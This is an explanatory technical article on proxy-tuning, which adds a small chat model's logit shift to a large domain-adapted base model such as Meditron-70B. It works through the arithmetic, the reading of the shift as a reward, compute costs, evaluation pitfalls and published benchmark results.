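# Applying a small general model's alignment shift to a large domain-adapted or multilingual base model

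## The problem and the arithmetic behind it

In 2023 a group centred on EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, released Meditron-70B, a large language model for medicine. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the group took Llama-2-70B, a general model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 48.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 99% of which came from medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. The new model beat Llama-2-70B on every medical benchmark in the paper's first comparison. However, it was not an assistant; the model card, *Meditron 70B*, describes it as a foundation model without instruction tuning, and the paper opens with a warning that the model is not yet fit to deliver its knowledge appropriately or safely.

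Suppose a hospital team wants Meditron-70B to answer doctors' questions but has no chat version of it. The team does have Llama-2-7B-chat, a general assistant a tenth of the size, and Llama-2-7B, the untuned model Meta built it from. Comparing the two small models' predictions shows how tuning changed them, and the proposal is to apply that change to the large medical model. The change may not fit, however, because neither small model has had Meditron-70B's medical training.

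### Base models, alignment and drift

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a text. At each step it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Llama 2), and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, because exam papers list one question after another. Alignment here means only the later training that makes a model respond to requests the way people want. This training usually starts with examples of instructions and good responses, then uses human judgements of which of two responses is better.

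Continued pretraining is further pretraining on new text, such as code, clinical notes, recent news or another language. In medicine, according to the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), it aims to give the model specialist knowledge that later fine-tuning can build on. It also changes the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. "Drift" below refers to this change. The target model is the drifted model whose behaviour the team wants to change.

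*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff et al., 2026) measured how far eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters drifted when trained on German medical text, by comparing each checkpoint's output distribution with that of the original model. After 1.9 billion tokens, the typical model had moved 90% as far as it eventually would, and larger models moved less. These models were instruction-tuned, and the researchers merged every checkpoint back with its source, so the figures do not transfer directly to a raw 70B base. Still, they suggest that a short run of continued pretraining is enough to produce most of the drift.

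The 7-billion-parameter version of Meditron shows how badly a drifted base model follows instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested Meditron-7B on 200 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark in which the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Each question was phrased five ways, and 99.0% of the responses contained no valid answer. Yet Hernández Cano and colleagues had measured 69.3% accuracy for the same model on the same benchmark by putting three solved examples in the prompt and taking the most probable answer. Hariprasad's test was strict, since it cut responses off at ten tokens, and the 69.3% varied a lot with the choice of examples, but neither comes close to explaining why the model could often pick the right answer yet hardly ever gave it when asked.

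Continuing to pretrain a model that is already aligned can wreck its alignment. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) ran ordinary next-token training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its score on a question-answering set about news articles fell from 34.71 to 0.2. The same training did not harm Qwen3-1.7B, nor did it harm the Llama model when the researchers trained only a small set of add-on weights. A team can avoid the risk by starting from the base model, but the resulting specialized model will not have learned to follow instructions.

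The standard remedy is direct tuning, which means training the target's own weights to follow instructions. Cost is one reason to look for an alternative. EPFL's group used 128 A100 processors for the 70B model, and at their reported 40,200 tokens per second, a single pass over the training text takes about thirteen days. Instruction tuning needs far less text, but the hardware still has to hold and update a 70B model. QLoRA reduces the hardware needed by training small add-on matrices on top of a compressed model. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) used it to tune a 70B Llama in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, so cost alone is a weaker reason than it first appears. Missing data may be a stronger reason, since good instruction data for a narrow specialty or a smaller language may not exist. Instruction tuning can also make the model forget some of what it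 learned in continued pretraining, a loss researchers sometimes call an "alignment tax". Finally, a team that can query the target but does not hold its weights cannot tune it.

Two alternatives help show when the small-model route is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Fleshman and Van Durme, who adapt the base model and then add back the difference in *weights* between the aligned and base models of the same size. This is possible for Meditron-70B because Meta also released Llama-2-70B-chat, but it requires an aligned model with the target's exact architecture, since the weights of a 7B network have no counterparts in a 70B one. The other alternative is to start from an aligned model and teach it the domain with instruction data. EPFLiGHT made *Apertus 70B MeditronFO*, a newer medical model, by supervised fine-tuning of Apertus-70B-Instruct on a medical corpus. This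 works for a team with the corpus and the hardware, but doesn't help one that already has a drifted base model and no means of training it.

### Adding the difference at each step

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call the method proxy-tuning. At every step all three models read the same text so far and score every possible next token. Write $s_T$ for the target's logits, $s_A$ for those of the small aligned model (the "expert" in this literature) and $s_B$ for those of the small base model (the "anti-expert"). The next token then comes from

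$$
\tilde p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\, s_T + \alpha\,(s_A - s_B) \,\big].
$$

The bracketed difference $s_A - s_B$ is the alignment shift. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the shift strength. Setting it to 0 leaves the target unchanged, and the default is 1.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule reads

$$
\tilde p \;\propto\; p_T \left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{\alpha}.
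$$

If tuning made a token eight times more likely in the small model, the method multiplies the target model's probability for that token by eight, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

A made-up example illustrates the rule and where drift arises. The prompt is a yes-or-no question about a drug, and only three continuations are possible: the answer "Yes", another exam question, or the word "Background", which opens many journal abstracts.

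| Next token | Small base | Small aligned | Ratio | General target | General target, shifted | Drifted target | Drifted target, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Another question | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| "Background" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The general target behaves much like the small base model, and the shift makes it answer the question. The drifted target, a medical model trained on millions of abstracts, has a strong tendency to write another one. Tuning halved the small model's modest probability of "Background", but a halving is too little for the medical model, which answers only about half the time after the shift. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 would bring "Yes" up to 94%, but it would also double, in logits, every other change that tuning made, including any mistaken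 ones.

What happens to the target's knowledge follows from the same rule. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$
\frac{\tilde p(a)}{\tilde p(b)} = \frac{p_T(a)}{p_T(b)} \left[\frac{p_A(a)/p_A(b)}{p_B(a)/p_B(b)}\right]^{\alpha}.
$$

Suppose that training on recent guidelines has led the target to give drug $a$ three times the probability of drug $b$, while the small base model wrongly favors $b$ by four to one. If the small aligned model also favors $b$ by four to one, the bracket equals 1 and the target's odds don't change. If alignment instead raised the small model's odds for $b$ to twelve to one, the bracket would be a third and the target would give the two drugs equal probability. The target's knowledge is therefore at risk when tuning changes the small model's odds, and a small model can be quite wrong about medicine without doing any harm. Whether tuning leaves such odds unchanged on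 unfamiliar text is an empirical question, and much of the later disagreement is about this question.

### The same difference read as a reward

The ratio of the two small models has a second interpretation, which comes from preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, in which a model earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$ and pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model under that objective is

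$$
\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),
$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).
$$

The first term is the implicit reward. Anyone who has an aligned model and its reference model can compute it for any text, without a separate reward model.

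The second term can't be computed in practice because $Z(x)$ sums over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best model. The implicit reward is therefore defined only up to a constant for each prompt. It can rank two answers to the same clinical question, but if an answer to one question scores 5 and an answer to another scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

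Rafailov and colleagues usually use a model that has had supervised fine-tuning as their reference, whereas the small base model in proxy-tuning has had none. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, show that the algebra still holds, because any tuned model is the best model for *some* reward relative to its base. For Llama-2-7B-chat against Llama-2-7B, that reward combines human preferences with everything the supervised stage taught the model about how to answer. This is useful when the target model cannot yet answer, but it makes the score a less pure measure of what people prefer.

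If the target replaces the reference, the small pair's reward stays the same, and the new penalty weight is $\beta'$, then the best model is proportional to $\pi_T\,(\pi_A/\pi_B)^{\beta/\beta'}$. This is the proxy-tuning rule with $\alpha = \beta/\beta'$, applied to whole responses, so for a fixed $\beta$, increasing the shift strength is equivalent to lowering the new penalty weight. Proxy-tuning only approximates this model because it rescales the probabilities at each token without accounting for how the response will end. Mitchell and colleagues use the same token-by-token approximation and acknowledge it.

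A team can thus use the small pair in two ways. It can add the shift while the target writes, which leaves the target's weights unchanged and lets the team vary $\alpha$ between requests. Or it can have the target write several responses, score them with the implicit reward, and train the target towards the better ones. Training changes the weights, so the hardware cost and the risk of forgetting return, but the team needs only prompts, not example answers. The small models affect every token at decoding time, including the ones that carry the medical facts, whereas in training they only score finished responses from the target.

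### What it needs and what it costs

Token-by-token addition requires the target and the two small models to share a vocabulary, so that logit number 4,012 refers to the same token in all three. They need not belong to the same model family. Continued pretraining can break this match. EPFL's group added tokens to the Llama vocabulary to mark citations, figures and formulas, and the general 7B pair has no logits for them. A team would have to leave such tokens unshifted or block them. If the vocabularies differ altogether, the models' predictions can be mapped to a common form. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's predictions into predictions over single bytes, which lets a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair steer Llama-3.1-8B, a general base model with a different tokenizer. Using the small models to compute a reward avoids the problem, since they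 can split a finished response into their own tokens.

The method also needs the target's logits, ideally for the full vocabulary. GPT-3.5's interface exposed only the five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues had to limit their experiments with it to multiple-choice questions.

Shen and colleagues count $L$ forward passes of the large model and $2L$ of the small ones for a response of $L$ tokens. If compute per pass grows in proportion to parameters, two 7B models add about 20% to the compute needed to run a 70B target, and all three models must be in memory at once. Mitchell and colleagues use speculative decoding, in which the small aligned model drafts several tokens and the combined system checks them together. This made sampling nearly 2.5 times faster without changing the output. Their large models were general, and the combined system would presumably reject more drafted tokens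 with a drifted target.

### Two things to measure

Success requires the model to gain instruction following and keep its domain knowledge. It has gained instruction following if it now answers the question in the form the user asked for. It has kept its domain knowledge if its answers are as accurate as those the untouched target could produce with a suitable prompt. The fair baseline for domain knowledge is the target with solved examples in its prompt, as in the 69.3% above, because without examples the same model scores close to nothing for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

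An ordinary accuracy score multiplies the share of questions that get a valid answer by the accuracy of those answers. If a target model gives valid answers to 10% of questions and gets 80% of those right, it scores 8%. If it gives valid answers to 95% after the shift and gets 60% of those right, it scores 57%. The score has risen sevenfold, while accuracy among valid answers has fallen by twenty points. Part of such a drop could come from harder questions entering the count, so both versions should be tested on the same questions with the format problem removed. There is also little room for loss. In the few-shot comparison by Hernández Cano and colleagues, medical pretraining raised the 70B model's average from 60.8% to 63.3%. A shift that lowers medical accuracy by three points would erase that 2.5-point gain, and with it the reason for using a medical model.

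Scores from a human or model judge fail in a different way, because they can level off while factual accuracy is still improving. Doll and colleagues tracked multiple-choice accuracy through training alongside GPT-5-mini's judgments of open-ended answers. The judge's preferences reached 90% of their final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, against 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factuality kept rising. Only six models gave usable curves for both measures, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so Doll and colleagues call it a tendency. It is still worrying for proxy-tuning, since a shift from a chat model is very likely to improve the qualities that a judge rewards first. Good form can also hide missing knowledge. Hariprasad found that Gemma 2, a small aligned model, gave the same wrong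 answer to all five phrasings of 77 out of 200 medical exam questions.

### Two directions of transfer

Few published experiments with this arithmetic match the hospital's problem, which is to move alignment from a small general model to a large specialized one. Many, including those of Mitchell and colleagues and the main tests of Liu and colleagues, move alignment from a small general pair to a large general model. Others involve a specialty but move domain skill from a small specialized model to a large general one. In their code experiments, Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python as the tuned small model, Llama-2-7B as its base, and general Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters as the targets. Their GPT-3.5 test moved knowledge of recent news in the same direction.

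The formula is the same in both directions, but the drift is in a different place. In the code experiments, the target and the small base model were trained similarly, so the shift starts from predictions that resemble the target's own. When the target is Meditron-70B, the shift starts from predictions that the target has moved away from. Good results on code, or on general targets that never drifted, are therefore only indirect evidence about the hospital's case.

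Shen and colleagues ran one of the few tests on specialist models. They steered the medical model Meditron-70B and the mathematics model Llemma-34B with either a general pair of small models, which lacks the target's domain training, or a matched pair, which has had comparable training. Their test doesn't quite cover a hospital's case, because they used proxy-tuning to imitate fine-tuning on particular tasks, and a hospital wants the broader habits of a chat assistant.

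There are three views on whether the shift still works on a domain-adapted or multilingual target. The first is that it carries over unchanged, because alignment mostly teaches manner and format, which a pair of small general models can supply to any target. The second is that the small models must share the target's domain, because the difference between them is reliable only on the kind of text they have learned to predict. The third is that guidance should apply to only some tokens, so that it shapes the form of the answer and leaves the specialist content to the target. This guidance can come from the small pair or from a single aligned model whose own predictions replace the difference.

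## The view that the shift carries over unchanged

On this view, the hospital does not need small medical models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat are about equally weak in medicine, so subtracting one model's logits from the other's should cancel most of their errors and leave the change that made the chat model answer questions, keep to the point and decline dangerous requests. If that change is the same for questions about cardiology as for questions about cooking, it can be applied to any target, and Meditron-70B supplies the medical knowledge. The case rests on a mathematical argument that holds for every target and on experiments with general models. In none of those experiments had the target gone through continued pretraining that the small pair had not.

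### What the mathematics guarantees

In preference training, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's own responses, of the log-ratio between its probabilities and the reference's. For any model $\pi$, some rearranging gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^* = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}.
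$$

The left side is the objective. The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$, the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

This argument holds wherever the reference model came from, so the drifted target can serve as the reference. If the small pair's reward stays the same, the best model is $\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_T\,(\pi_A/\pi_B)^{\alpha}$, which is the proxy-tuning rule. This result is exact for whole responses, however far the target has drifted. It also gives a reason to expect the domain knowledge to survive, because the penalty now keeps the model close to Meditron-70B rather than to Llama 2. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) use the same derivation in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*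 to justify ThinkLogit, their version of the method for transferring reasoning.

The guarantee is limited because any reward, even a mistaken one, produces a formula of this form. If the small pair's reward favors a wrong treatment, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is still the best model for that reward. The view therefore requires the reward to be right on medical text, or at least neutral between medical facts.

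The step from whole responses to single tokens adds an approximation, which ThinkLogit's derivation passes over. The exact rule for the next token is

$$
\pi_{\text{new}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p_T(x_t)\left(\frac{p_A(x_t)}{p_B(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha} V(x_{\le t}),
$$

where $V$ looks ahead: it is the average, over all the ways the target might finish the response, of the product of the remaining ratios, each raised to the power $\alpha$. Proxy-tuning leaves $V$ out. When the target is the small base model itself and $\alpha$ is 1, this costs nothing, because the ratios average to exactly 1 at every step. For any other target they need not. In the made-up drug question with three possible continuations, the one-step average is 1.04 for the general target and 0.82 for the drifted one.

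Omitting $V$ does harm when $V$ differs between candidate tokens. Suppose that after writing "Background", the medical model goes on to write an abstract, and that the small pair disfavors every sentence of it. The exact rule would lower the probability of "Background" to account for the whole abstract. Proxy-tuning adjusts that probability using only the word's own ratio, and applies the other penalties once the model is already writing the abstract. Drift probably makes such cases more common, although none of the experiments on general models measures this.

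### When the target's knowledge survives

Proxy-tuning changes the target's log-odds between tokens $a$ and $b$ by $\alpha\,[\delta(a)-\delta(b)]$, where $\delta(a) = \log p_A(a) - \log p_B(a)$ is how much tuning shifted token $a$'s log-probability in the small model. The view is therefore that tuning shifts tokens for rival facts by about the same amount, and shifts tokens by different amounts only when they begin different kinds of response.

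A hypothetical case shows how large an error would make the claim fail. Suppose the target model gives the right medical term a probability of 0.60 and a common wrong term 0.30. In the small model, tuning lowered the right term by 0.5 and raised the wrong one by 0.5, perhaps because human raters preferred the more familiar word.

| Next token | Target | Shift | After the shift, $\alpha = 0.5$ | After the shift, $\alpha = 1$ |
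|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right term | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Common wrong term | 0.30 | +0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At the default strength, the wrong term becomes more likely than the right one. At half strength, the right term is still more likely, but a model that samples its words would pick the wrong term 40% of the time instead of 30%. The right term stays ahead as long as $\alpha$ times the difference in shifts is below $\ln(0.60/0.30) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The difference here is 1, so the wrong term overtakes the right one once $\alpha$ passes 0.69.

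How much the shifts must differ to change the target's answer depends on how strongly it favors the correct one. If the target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.05, the shifts would have to differ by 2.9, while at 0.45 and 0.40 a difference of 0.12 is enough. A moderately noisy shift would therefore preserve the medical facts the target has learned well and damage those it only just gets right. Those may well include many of the facts that Meditron-70B gets right and Llama-2-70B gets wrong, since Meditron's lead is so small.

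Equal shifts can still make an answer worse. If the chat model lowers the scores of both drug names in favor of a sentence advising the user to see a doctor, the target's knowledge is intact but doesn't appear in the answer.

Liu and colleagues point out that the same sum can be regrouped as $s_A + (s_T - s_B)$. The small chat model then provides the starting scores, and the term in brackets corrects them by adding the difference between the target and the small base. For a general target, that difference is mostly the benefit of size, but for Meditron-70B it also includes medical knowledge and a habit of writing abstracts, all added with the same weight. Mitchell and colleagues worried that the correction could become extreme for rare tokens, which small models predict poorly, so they tried switching it off for tokens outside the small chat model's most probable set. Factual errors per prompt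 fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with the loosest cut-off but rose to 0.352 with a stricter one, so the extreme corrections had done little harm. However, their targets were general, and a medical target would need large corrections for the rare terms that make it useful.

### Early results on general models

Mitchell and colleagues used their 2023 method, emulated fine-tuning, to separate what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute. With models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, they combined a large base model with a small pair, and a small base model with a large pair. GPT-4 rated the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy, and a larger pair mostly improved helpfulness. A large base with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy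 between the small chat model and the large one.

This matches the view's prediction that facts come from the target. The helpfulness result fits less well, because it implies that a 7B pair does not capture everything that tuning teaches a 70B model. The ratings are also rough. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error, although the researchers mostly sided with GPT-4 when they checked a sample of the disagreements.

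Liu and colleagues tested the same arithmetic on established benchmarks in 2024. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-7B to steer the larger general Llama 2 base models, and compared the results with Meta's chat models of the same size. Averaged over five tests, proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between base and chat model at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. These figures made the method look like a substitute for direct tuning, but they come from targets with no drift. Results also varied widely between tests, as the 70B scores show.

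| Test of the 70B model | Base | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen), lower is better | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA), open answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| Misleading questions (TruthfulQA), multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
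| Arithmetic word problems (GSM) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |

The last column is calculated from rounded scores, so its mean differs slightly from the published 88.1%. The shift closed nearly all of the gap on tests that measure the manner of a response, and much less on tests that measure reasoning. On GSM, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored higher than the small chat model's 23.0 but almost 20 points lower than the directly tuned model. With a 13B target, the same pair closed 77% of the GSM gap, so the shortfall grew as the target became larger relative to the pair.

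Some of that shortfall came from what the chat pair had learned rather than from the method. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on GSM problems instead, the 70B target scored 53.9, against 67.9 for a 70B model trained directly on the same problems. This closed 76% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models. A hospital using an ordinary chat pair would not have the benefit of such task-specific tuning.

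The proxy-tuned 70B model's lead on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions looks more like caution than better-preserved knowledge. It gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge better. But TruthfulQA counts a refusal as true, so a cautious model can score well without knowing more. Outright refusals explain little of the difference, since the proxy-tuned model's share of informative answers was only one point lower. Softer hedging may explain more. The words that the shift promoted most, measured on the 13B model, typically occur in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "depending on several factors", which often make an answer true without adding a fact. On a multiple-choice test, which leaves no room for hedging, the proxy-tuned model is nine points behind.

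Liu and colleagues also measured how much the shift raised the probability of each token that the proxy-tuned 13B model chose in its GSM solutions, compared with the base model. The average rise was 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model decides what to calculate, and 0.056 on the right side, where it fills in the result. They take this as a sign that tuning affects reasoning and style more than facts. The figures fit that reading, but the rise on the right side could also be small simply because the base model is already confident there. After "16 − 3 =", it probably already gives 13 a high probability, and a token that starts at 0.95 can rise by no more than 0.05. The preceding text rarely determines the name of a drug in the same way, so the small rise on the right side is weak evidence about specialist terms.

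### How similar the shifts are

If tuning mainly teaches manner, different models should change in similar ways when they learn from the same examples. *Cross-model Control* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that they do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B separately on 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4, then recorded how each model's log-probabilities had changed on the same responses. They compared these changes using the Sinkhorn divergence, which is roughly how much one set of values must be moved to match another. The divergence between the two Llama models was 0.658, and it rose to 3.522 when one of them learned from arithmetic problems instead. Comparisons with Mistral, which has a different vocabulary, showed the same pattern.

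The measurement supports a general resemblance, but not the claim that the shift carries over unchanged. It averages over a whole vocabulary and 50 general prompts, but a difference of 0.69 between two terms is enough to flip a medical answer. All three models were also general models, so their similarity is no evidence about a model later trained mostly on medical papers.

Wu and colleagues then used this resemblance to correct several large models with one small one. They trained a 110-million-parameter model to correct a frozen Llama-2-7B by adding the small model's logits to the large one's, then applied the same small model to other models. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, it raised Llama-2-70B's win rate from 11.55% to 49.81% and Mistral-7B's from 6.83% to 33.29%. The correction transferred to both models, though Mistral's win rate stayed well below the 79.91% it reached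 when they tuned it directly.

In their comparison with proxy-tuning, an ordinary pair of 110-million-parameter models, one tuned and one not, lowered the 70B model's win rate from 11.55% to 8.59%. The pair had learned from the same instructions, so the content of the tuning was not the cause. Presumably models that small predict text too poorly for their difference to be useful to a 70B target. If so, the shift can carry over unchanged only when the small models are above some level of competence, and a general 7B pair might fall below that level on clinical text even if it is well above it on everyday requests.

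In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. They took solutions that a 32B Qwen-2.5 model wrote after this training and gave them, one token at a time, to the same model before training. The earlier model's top choice matched the next token at 95.2% of positions. The disagreements were mainly at words that begin a check, a new approach or a retreat from an error. This is perhaps the clearest example of what the view assumes, which is that training changes the model's choices at a few turning points and leaves the content alone.

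These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the untrained model was given the trained model's own text, which makes each next word easier to guess. When Ouyang and colleagues added a smaller pair's shift, agreement rose only to 96.4%, so the shift removed about a quarter of the disagreements. They also found that transfer worked better when the small pair's shift pointed in a direction more like the large model's own, so the degree of similarity affects the results even among models of one family.

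### Newer models and the transfer of reasoning

The best recent evidence for this view comes from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, which combined Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. The two families have different developers, training data and tokenizers. On MMLU, a four-option exam across many subjects, Llama scored 27.8% without examples, barely above chance, and the small instruction-tuned model scored 35.2%. The combination scored 59.5%. Most of the knowledge behind that score must have come from Llama, which needed the small pair to give its answers the right form. On arithmetic problems, with five solved examples in the prompt, Llama scored 55.3%, the small instruction-tuned model 51.9%, and the combination 76.6%.

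This experiment comes closer to testing drift than the Llama 2 experiments do, because Llama-3.1's predictions never matched those of the small OLMo base. A target and a pair can evidently differ a good deal and still work together. But both were trained on broad general text, so the target's output resembled the small pair's training data. A medical target is more likely to produce text that the small pair predicts badly.

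Other work from 2025 transfers reasoning ability rather than chat behavior. Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of various sizes, each consisting of a Qwen-2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning, to steer larger base models from the same family. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 32B target recovered an average of 84.8% of the gain from direct reinforcement learning with a 14B pair, but only 63.4% with a 7B pair. The same 7B pair recovered 83.9% on a 14B target, which led them to suggest that a large gap in capability hinders transfer. The hospital's pair is a tenth of the size of its target, so its recovery would probably be at the lower end even without drift.

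Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B and an 8B pair. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 82.2% on grade-school problems, but only from 5.9% to 7.1% on olympiad problems. They note that the small model had trained on the kinds of problem where the gain was largest, which suggests that the shift depends partly on the training material and isn't wholly a change in the manner of answering.

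ThinkLogit bears on drift because, unusually, its small pair had domain training that the target lacked, the reverse of the hospital's situation. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, while the small aligned model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, began as a version of Qwen with extra mathematical pretraining. The average score over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding rose from 35.0 to 42.5. This closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, and 30% of the gap to one tuned on 800,000.

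The result shows that a shift can still work when the pair and target differ in domain training. However, four of the six benchmarks were mathematical, so the pair was better adapted to the test material than the target was. A general pair attached to Meditron-70B would be less adapted to medical text than its target. ThinkLogit also worked on instruction-tuned Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models after a rough matching of vocabularies by spelling, with a gain of up to 25.9 points on a mathematics test. Those targets could already follow instructions, so the pair only had to lengthen their reasoning.

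Two further experiments by Zhang and colleagues are evidence against the idea that a shift is a generic style that any pair can supply. Replacing the 1.5B pair with a 7B one raised the target's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 22.5 to 35.8, so much of what transferred depended on the pair's ability. They also trained the small reasoning model on mathematics problems that either it or the target, but not both, had answered correctly. Fitting the pair to the target in this way improved the mathematics scores overall, which shows that the original shift was not a perfect match. The science score also rose slightly, from 41.8 to 42.4, but the coding score fell from 54.1 to 52.4.

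### How strongly to apply it

If the shift carried over perfectly, the default strength would be right for every target. Published sweeps mostly support a strength near 1, but what improves differs from one sweep to another.

| Work | Task | Effect of shift strength |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Misleading questions | Truthfulness rises all the way to 2.0; informativeness peaks at 0.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Open-ended instructions | Best at 1.0 |
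| Ouyang and colleagues | Mathematics | Good from 0.3 to 1.5, best at 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Best at 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. Wu and colleagues used only 50 prompts, on which a small model trained too briefly did better at a strength of 2.0 and one trained too long did better at 0.75. The right strength therefore depends partly on the pair. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the same formula to questions about images, reports gains at every strength from 0.1 to 1.0, but near 1.5 the large model's score approaches the small one's. High strengths are risky because the choice of token depends less on the target's probabilities as $\alpha$ grows. In the limit, the model picks whichever token tuning raised the most.

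Applying the pair's shift at every step can cause failures at the default strength too. Zhang and colleagues describe a steered model working on a game in which players remove tokens from a stack. The model correctly worked out that a stack of 21 is a winning position, then listed 21 among the losing ones. This error hid the pattern, and the model went back to checking stacks one at a time until it ran out of space. In other cases, when it lacked the idea needed to solve the problem, it repeated the same derivation for more than a thousand tokens of text. The July 2025 version of *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) had already noted that adding the shift at every step can make the output repetitive. These target models had not drifted, so the failures come from the method itself.

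Drift makes the strength harder to choose because some of the problems it causes call for a higher value and others for a lower one. In the made-up drug question, the medical model needed a strength of about 2 before it reliably answered instead of starting an abstract. In the example with two medical terms, anything above 0.69 produced the wrong one. If both problems arise in the same response, no single strength solves them, because any value high enough to correct the form would also change the fact.

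## The view that the small models must share the target's domain

If no single strength suits a drifted target, a different pair of small models might. On the second view, the hospital should measure the shift between Meditron-7B and an instruction-tuned copy of it, because only a model trained on similar medical text can show how tuning changes a medical model. Shen and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024, when they compared proxy-tuning with their own method, Co-LLM. Theirs still appears to be the only published experiment that tests both a general pair and a domain-matched pair on the same specialist targets.

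### The comparison

The targets were Llemma-34B, a mathematics model, and Meditron-70B. Shen and colleagues tuned the small models separately for each test, on 7,473 grade-school word problems (GSM), 7,498 competition problems (MATH) or 4,719 biomedical questions (BioASQ). They then tested each system on new questions from the same source, using 200 from GSM, 750 from MATH and 310 from BioASQ. All systems used greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token.

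The general pair was almost certainly Llama-2-7B before and after this tuning, and the matched pair Llemma-7B or Meditron-7B before and after. The paper's appendix doesn't name the checkpoints, and the paper's code page, clinicalml's *Co-LLM*, lists the models but not the pairs. The pairs are inferred from the labels in the results, each of which gives a target and one small model, and from the paper's description of proxy-tuning.

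| System | GSM | MATH | BioASQ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist target, untuned | 14.5 | 6.3 | 33.7 |
| Tuned Llama-2-7B alone | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| Specialist target with general pair | 30.0 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| Specialist target with matched pair | 58.5 | 23.7 | 35.6 |
| Llama-2-70B, untuned | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-70B with general pair | 52.5 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-70B, tuned with QLoRA | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |

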